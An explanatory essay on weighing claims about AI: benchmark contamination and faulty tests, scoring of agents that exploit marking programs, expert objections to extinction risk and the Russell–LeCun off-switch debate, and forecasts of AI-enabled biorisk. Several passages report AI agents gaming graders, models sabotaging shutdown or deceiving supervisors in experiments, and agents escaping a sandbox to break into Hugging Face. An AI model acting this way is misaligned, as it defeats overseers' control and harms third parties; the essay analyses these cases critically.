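If 30% of a test's problems leaked into the training data and the system remembers their answers, a system that can solve 60% of new problems will score 72%. The best check is to write new problems of the same difficulty after the system's training has ended. A much lower score on these suggests that the system remembered answers to the old ones. If the score stays about the same, anyone who still suspects contamination should explain how it could have affected problems that didn't exist during training.

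Faulty problems in a test usually make AI systems' scores too low. SWE-bench asks AI systems to fix faults in real programs and checks each fix with automatic tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. They rejected about two thirds, often because the instructions were unclear or the tests could fail a correct fix. OpenAI then released 500 screened problems as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of AI's programming ability.

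The screening missed some faulty problems. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every solution written without seeing the answers, no system could score more than about 84% honestly. Some of the tests are less strict than that, but a score well above 84% would still be a reason to check whether the system had seen the answers in training. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well.

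Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, published a corrected version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Low scores on the earlier version were therefore partly due to errors in the test. Errors in a benchmark are a reason to doubt its low scores as well as its high ones, unless we know whether they raise or lower scores.

Scoring choices can matter just as much. In June 2026 METR published three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, because the result depended on how it scored the model's attempts, and it warned that the figures weren't robust. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a system attempts 100 tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours. It solves 50 properly, fails 30 and passes 20 by exploiting a flaw in the marking program. The last column uses Ord's half-life formula from the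 previous section.

| How the 20 exploits count | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 8 hours |
| Left out | 62.5% | about 12 hours |
| As successes | 70% | about 15.5 hours |

The system behaved the same way in all three rows. The top row is the one to use for judging how much honest work it can do, though it may understate this, because a system that cheats might have solved some of those tasks properly if cheating had been impossible. The bottom row is useful for judging whether the system can get past a marking program. A company that published only the bottom row would mislead most of its readers, even though the calculation was real. When METR gives all three readings, sceptics can see how much the result depends on which one is chosen.

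### What a company's motive is worth

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* says OpenAI and Anthropic have turned mathematics into an unusual form of marketing. Doubters often cite a company's commercial motive as if it settled whether a result is real.

Bayes' rule shows what the motive can do. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true. A company with much to gain might announce 90% of its true results of this kind and 45% of the false ones, through wishful thinking or careless checking. The likelihood ratio of its announcement is then 2, and the probability rises to 33%. A more careful laboratory with nothing to sell might announce 90% of its true results but only 9% of the false ones. That gives a ratio of 10 and a probability of 71%. (All these figures are invented.)

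The company's motive makes the announcement weaker evidence for the claim, but the announcement would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to announce a result if it were false than if it were true. Even if the company announced every result, true or false, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%.

Now suppose an outside team runs its own test, which would confirm 90% of true claims and 3% of false ones. A success is then 30 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together with the company's announcement, a success raises the probability that the claim is true to about 94%. A sceptic who distrusted the company's motive and gave its announcement no weight would still reach 88%, since that motive doesn't affect the outcome of a test the company didn't run.

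The outside test must be independent, though. Five newspapers that repeat a press release add no more evidence than the followers of Goldman's guru. A laboratory that reuses contaminated test problems will reproduce the inflated score. Sceptics who think a check was compromised should therefore point to the data, access or people that the checkers shared with the company. In the Mythos case, that would mean finding a fault in AISI's simulated network or in how it counted successes. For Navier–Stokes, anyone can run the Lean code, and OpenAI's wish for publicity doesn't affect whether a step passes Lean's check.

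A company's motive for making a claim remains a good reason to doubt it when nobody outside the company can check it. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's system had benefited from unpublished drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out that data derived from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. That may be true, but the evidence is in OpenAI's records, and the company has an interest in the answer. Buckmaster also has an interest, because he is competing for the credit.

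OpenAI also says a single agent wrote nearly every one of the 722 manuscripts in response to a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. Without access to the model, mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct but not how much help the model needed to find it.

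## On what grounds do experts dismiss the risks of AI?

Unlike a mathematical proof, the claim that AI will kill everyone can't be checked in advance. But an outsider who hears experts dismiss that danger can still ask for their reasons, and see whether those reasons are about the danger itself or the people who warn of it.

### A survey of objections

Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, collected such reasons for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human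 scientists. The table omits one statement, about whether AIs might deserve moral concern.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
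| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

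The 43% who thought the risks overstated and the 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it. The three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, but disagreed much more about whether people could always turn a misbehaving AI off.

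The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since every average is a multiple of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example). Most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship, ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. They may have shared teachers and reading as well as opinions.

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that people can always turn AIs off at 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it at 1.8.

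The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Field asked about terms such as "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give a system reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated. It accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

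Field gives conflicting figures for how many respondents knew about instrumental convergence. He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. He also reports that 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name, so the other 37% must have known at least a little about it.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, just as few people who reject astrology learn its vocabulary. The fellowship could also produce some of the correlation if it attracts people who are already worried and then teaches them the terms.

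His survey included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents then rated the statements again, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning methods.

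Seven dismissals come up often in public debate. Some are about how AI would or wouldn't do harm, some are about the evidence for an estimate of how likely harm is, and others are only about the people giving the warning.

| Dismissal | What it concerns | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away | mechanism (its timing) | people can prepare later |
| AI is a tool without drives | mechanism | harm requires a built-in motive |
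| People can switch it off | mechanism | someone will notice in time and still be able to act |
| Extinction has no precedent | evidence | a future with advanced AI will resemble the past |
| The probabilities are guesses | evidence | an unreliable number is no reason to act |
| Past alarms were false | the speakers | today's warnings are like the earlier ones |
| The warnings serve their authors | the speakers | people without that interest would not give them |

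### "Too far away"

Andrew Ng, who helped found the research team Google Brain, made the best-known version of this argument when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." A year earlier, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he had said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

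In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell points out that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also finds Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

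The time people can safely wait before preparing for a problem is the time until it arrives minus the time preparation takes. If the problem is hundreds of years away, as Ng suggests, they can wait a long time. But researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better than people by 2042, which is 16 years away. If preparation takes 20 years, people should have started already.

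Ng's remark about productive work is a better argument than the comparison with Mars. Engineers who tried in 2015 to design safeguards for systems that nobody could describe might well have wasted their time. But that objection weakens as the systems are built and researchers can test them. Part of Ng's evidence was that translation programs trained on far more text than any person has read still translated much worse than people. This is no longer a good sign of how far AI has to go.

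Ng's conclusion has stayed the same while his reasons have changed. In 2023 he wrote "I don't see how it can lead to human extinction", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*, and asked people to send him arguments on both sides. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science", as Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports. Having several reasons for one opinion is fine, but anyone who relied on his estimate of hundreds of years should know that he now relies mainly on other arguments.

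Some writers say that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, makes no sense or may never exist. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees either, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. Writers in the magazine Noema, who call extinction by a rogue AI "an unlikely prospect", appeal to consensus, saying that the possibility of superintelligence is "far from a consensus view in the AI community". They then assume it is possible and examine how it might cause extinction, which is the more useful part of their case.

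### A tool without drives

Yann LeCun has long argued that AIs won't have instincts such as self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point when he says that stories of AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". They are right that intelligence doesn't come with a wish to dominate, and Stuart Russell agrees. But he thinks a machine would try to survive anyway, because it can't achieve its objective if someone switches it off.

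LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published the article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. Russell said the best strategy for fetching the coffee must then include pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, desire for power or wish to live.

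The calculation is short. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person will switch it off beforehand with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect a reward of 1 − p. If it presses the button, it can expect 1, so it will press the button however small p is. Now suppose that the attempt fails with probability q, and that the designers have made the robot lose c for hurting someone. The robot can then expect 1 − q − c from pressing the button, and will do so only if

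p > q + c.

Most of the objections in the discussion were about q or c. Zador said that attacking people would be risky because they would fight back, which makes q large. If p is 1% and q is 5%, the robot will leave the person alone even without a penalty. But a more capable robot might reduce q to 0.1%, so the risk of a fight would deter the most powerful machines least. Zador replied that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and wouldn't need to kill anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off.

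LeCun and Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, wanted a large c. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why people would be so stupid as to build one. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there would be far too many exceptions for designers to think of and write into the objective, and that designers would be under pressure to sell AI before it was safe. In the formula, they need a penalty for every harmful shortcut, including those they haven't thought of.

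Zador also compared the murderous robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely. Whether avoiding shutdown is equally unlikely depends on the range of objectives a machine might have. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on keeps nine others within reach. If the machine's objective ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, the best one will require staying on nine times out of ten. This supports Russell, but developers don't choose objectives at random, and they can train a machine to accept shutdown. The disagreement is then over how reliably they can do so, which neither the coffee example nor the comparison with brakes can settle.

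LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that "you can turn it off" then. This argument holds for tasks that end, although the robot could already have hurt someone on the way. It doesn't cover an objective with no end point, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another participant had given as an example. LeCun added that people could physically attack even a superintelligent machine, just as a virus can kill a person.

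As a last defence, he proposed a second machine built only to stop dangerous ones. He said it would always win if it had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio doubted that one AI could reliably supervise another. In a common method for generating pictures, one neural network makes them and a second classifies them as real or fake. Bengio pointed out that if the second network stops learning, the first ends up producing one kind of picture that the second classifies as real. A powerful AI might exploit fixed weaknesses in the AI supervising it in the same way.

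Russell's best example came from LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks once it saw the bad effects. Russell said this proved his point, because competent people had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since the company had corrected the mistake. He thought they might agree that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to change it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system that has a bad objective and can't be corrected.

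Bengio worried that people would have less time to correct mistakes as systems became more powerful. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. Two experts could therefore agree entirely about how the harm would happen and still disagree about whether the risk deserves attention.

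One of LeCun's arguments is out of date. In 2019 he wrote that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous", and that without even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous system, people debating the risks were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was reasonable then, but companies now run AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

Rodney Brooks, a well-known roboticist, dismisses the risk because he thinks any program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals people had set would also understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answers that the program could understand this and still not count them as problems, because they weren't part of its objective. Brooks's argument would work only if a machine that understood what people want also pursued it.

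### The off switch, experiments and Hugging Face

One ground for dismissing the risks of AI is that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. Alan Turing considered switching machines off "at strategic moments" long before there was any AI to worry about, but he had little faith in the idea. Russell says that a superintelligent machine would expect the attempt and prevent it. He thinks "just switch it off" is no more helpful than telling someone to beat AlphaGo, a champion program at the board game Go, by putting stones on the right squares. His reply is convincing only for machines that can out-plan the people in charge of them. People can switch off today's systems, provided they know that something is wrong.

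Researchers have looked for instrumental convergence by giving a model a task and letting it find out that someone is about to shut it down or replace it. In some trials, some models have sabotaged the shutdown or deceived their supervisors. This shows that, as Russell expected, a model can treat shutdown as an obstacle even though nobody programmed it to want to live. The researchers designed the situations to provoke this behaviour, so we can't infer from these trials how often it would happen in ordinary use. The models may also be imitating the thousands of stories about rebellious machines they learned from. In some tests, a clear instruction to allow the shutdown made sabotage rarer but didn't end it.

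In July 2026 an incident outside the laboratory became part of the argument about AI risk. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

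The agents gained unauthorised access because it was useful for another purpose, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But METR's explanation involves a test score, not survival, so the attack is not evidence that the agents wanted to stay on. The attack does bear on whether an off switch would help, since a switch is of little use to people who don't know that their system is the one attacking. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took another five days to announce that its own models were responsible.

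Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call" and linked it to cheating and deception that researchers had seen in controlled tests. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objected that calling an agent reckless shifts the blame from the company that designed it and failed to contain it. She sees deceptive behaviour as evidence about the developer's precautions, not about "an emergent will by the software".

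Several well-known critics agree with her. Yann LeCun discussed the attack in an interview covered by Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026) in *I think he’s completely deluded*. *Está delirando*, from the Argentine news site El Destape, adds that, in LeCun's view, the agents did what their designers had built them to do and better security could have prevented the trouble. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, and that journalists panicked because they accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products were.

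Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, also says that the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do", but this doesn't reassure him. He cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had complained to executives months before the incident about poor monitoring during tests, and that the executives wanted the tests to go ahead as quickly as possible. Marcus has doubted for decades that neural networks can reach general intelligence, yet he wants OpenAI's management replaced. His case shows that an expert can doubt what AI can do and still worry about its dangers.

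The critics are right that the attack can be explained without attributing a will to the machine, but Russell's argument never relied on machines having one. He was describing a system that does what its developers trained it to do and causes harm they didn't intend. The incident is harder to reconcile with LeCun's expectation in 2019 that only very stupid people would leave out the safeguards. If he is right about the sandboxes, one of the world's leading AI companies did something close to that. LeCun also predicted mistakes like those made with early aircraft, and people can learn from this one. The attack therefore supports his view that such failures have ordinary engineering causes, but not his confidence that developers will deal with those causes beforehand.

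Ng calls the attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved" in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He also compares AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding faults and fixing them. This is a serious argument about how AI could become safe, and it holds as long as people survive each failure and learn from it, as they did in July. Those who fear extinction think one failure might leave nobody alive to fix the fault, and we can't judge from the history of aviation whether they are right.

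### No precedent and no reliable probability

Russell has heard AI researchers argue that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. In a more careful version of this argument, the base rate of human extinction is zero, and any estimate should start there.

The record does contain some information. Our species has lasted roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting that long would be

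0.99³⁰⁰⁰,

or about one in 12 trillion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1% a century, although this inference isn't quite as strong as it looks, since only survivors can do the calculation. But none of those centuries contained advanced AI, so the record says very little about the risk from it. Another reference class would be species that met a more capable one, many of which people have wiped out. That class gives an alarming base rate, but those species didn't design and train their rivals. Neither class fits well enough to replace an argument about how AI would behave.

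In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a suitable record of past events nor a tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think they are mostly expressing intuitions as numbers. The range of published estimates supports this view. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

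Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism that the numbers are guesses applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, so someone who makes it can't also be confident that the risk is negligible. Governments must also decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the available precautions are useless or too expensive. The criticism is a good reason to prefer precautions, such as better security for AI tests, that would be worth having over a wide range of probabilities, and to distrust a policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 1%.

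### What experts estimate

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from AI. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about a wider outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

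| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| XPT AI experts | catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| AI Impacts respondents | extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over our future. Field puts the share at roughly 40%. The estimates are higher than the XPT's partly because they include outcomes in which people survive but lose control. Most versions of the question also had no deadline, and the respondents hadn't discussed their answers with anyone who disagreed.

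The typical expert in these surveys doesn't dismiss the risk. A 3% risk is not negligible, since most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing. If the AI Impacts respondents are at all representative, LeCun's "zero concerns" is a minority view even among researchers who doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. Superforecasters come much closer to dismissing the risk, and their median estimate is about one eighth of the AI experts'.

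Months of discussion in the XPT barely narrowed that gap. Different views on whether AGI will arrive explain only part of it. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. The organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most didn't want to change their forecasts.

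Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussions were too superficial. With 59 questions to cover, participants never concentrated on the main disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. Many superforecasters told him that the recent progress was probably hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. His account covers only the groups he saw, but it suggests that the two sides may not have heard each other's best arguments before failing to agree.

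The track records don't settle the matter either. The superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI test scores, but this is little reason to discount their low estimates of risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much, since if humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only about 1.03 (0.9962 / 0.97).

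### Past alarms

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared fears of AI to those of weavers who attacked mechanical looms. "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared," he wrote. Sarah Guo, a technology investor, has said people once thought everything "from trains to electricity" would be the end of the world.

Victorian doctors wrongly speculated that the speed and shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, but they weren't predicting the end of humanity. Neither were the New Yorkers who wanted electric cables put underground after a series of fatal accidents. The Large Hadron Collider, a giant physics experiment, is a closer match to AI because some people feared it would destroy the Earth, and in 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop it. Specialists examined that fear and rejected it almost unanimously, whereas specialists in AI are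 divided. The feared computer failures of the year 2000 mostly didn't happen, but programmers had spent years preventing them, so the warnings may have been right.

We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often specialists are wrong when many of them warn that their own technology could kill everyone. There have been too few such warnings. Russell also objects to the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance, since Turing, Minsky and Norbert Wiener all raised concerns about it.

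People who warn about AI have still made mistakes that sceptics can fairly hold against them. In 2023 a think tank called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they went badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction, so it wasn't strictly a false alarm, but the threshold was much too low. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates, which may be honest but means his warnings can't be proved wrong by any particular year. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive within five to 20 years, so his forecast can't be called a false alarm before 2043.

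### The motives of people who warn

Ng now bases his doubts more on AI companies' motives than on dates. In the speech NDTV Profit reports, he said that talk of extinction brings the companies publicity, persuades investors that the technology is powerful, and helps get rules passed against free models that compete with theirs. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accuses the companies of trying to "manufacture a crisis" because they have no other protection from competitors. LeCun also says he worries more about large companies shaping the rules in their favour than about extinction.

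They may be right that companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules, but the danger could still be real. As with announced results, a motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. That motive also can't explain warnings from people who don't have it. Most AI Impacts respondents were not running companies that would gain from regulation, and their median estimate was still at least 5%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before warning that AI companies could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

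People who dismiss the risk have financial interests too. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "cheap" and "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. Ng and LeCun have both founded AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's figure because of his employer should discount Huang's dismissal for the same reason, and would then have to judge the risk by arguments about what AI systems would do.

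## Were experts too doubtful or too worried about AI and biological risk?

One danger smaller than extinction is that a language model might help someone cause an epidemic, and researchers can test parts of this danger. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked specialists to make predictions about it. The specialists expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did. We don't yet know whether their estimates of the danger itself were too high or too low.

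### The virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (preventing harm from dangerous organisms) and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things LLMs might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the risk in 2028.

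One of the 13 was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about working out what went wrong in an experiment, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The median expert thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if an LLM could match that team.

Most respondents didn't expect it until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. LLMs had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

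More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so they were well placed to judge how hard the questions were. But biologists have no special practice in predicting progress in AI, which they needed to do to say when an LLM would be able to answer the questions. The generalist forecasters also expected LLMs to take longer than they did, as forecasters have with most other AI tests.

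Taken literally, the survey implied that the median expert should have raised their estimate of the annual risk to 1.5% as soon as o3's result came out. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate. But a respondent who gives a higher risk "if AI passes the test" may not think that passing it creates the danger. An LLM passing five years early is also a sign that AI in general is progressing faster than expected, which could be the real reason for the higher figure.

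The experts seem to have read a great deal into the written test. When Williams and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% they gave for the test. That difference could easily be noise, but being able to make a live virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than any test score is, so it is odd that their estimate for the test wasn't far lower.

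They also thought that precautions could undo most of the increase. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing LLMs' safety rules and the law required sellers of made-to-order genetic material to check their customers and orders. These figures are also untested opinions.

### The trial with beginners

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices in practice. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models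 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

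| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumed by the trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to the result, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. If knowing the subject were enough to forecast well, one would expect the opposite order. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

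The ranking is uncertain, however, because there were only 17 virologists. The clearest difference was between the virologists' 40% for the group with LLMs and the 20% that everyone else predicted, and even this wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065). The differences between the superforecasters and the two groups of experts combined were further from significance. Parry and colleagues also randomly resampled their data many times, and the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples.

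The ratios also make the virologists look better. Their medians imply that LLMs would multiply a beginner's chance of success by about 1.3, which is a smaller effect than the superforecasters' medians imply. The virologists' main mistake was about beginners, whom they expected to do well even without AI. (A ratio of two medians needn't match what any particular virologist thought, so this is only a rough comparison.)

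The trial gives much better evidence about how often beginners succeed than about how much LLMs help them. If 27% of beginners with LLMs could complete the core tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that most forecasters expected. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes in the group with LLMs would have put that group ahead.

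Hong and colleagues therefore looked at other measures. The group with LLMs had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% on one of the core tasks, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks in one statistical model, the researchers estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is less reliable than the measure they registered in advance. Together, the results suggest that LLMs from mid-2025 helped a little, and they make a very large effect less likely.

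### Test scores, practical help and epidemics

The forecasters' two errors are compatible because they were about different things. An LLM can correctly answer a virologist's question without making a beginner much better at laboratory work, and a beginner who does get better is still a long way from causing an epidemic. The step from correct answers to laboratory skill and the step from that skill to an epidemic therefore each need their own evidence.

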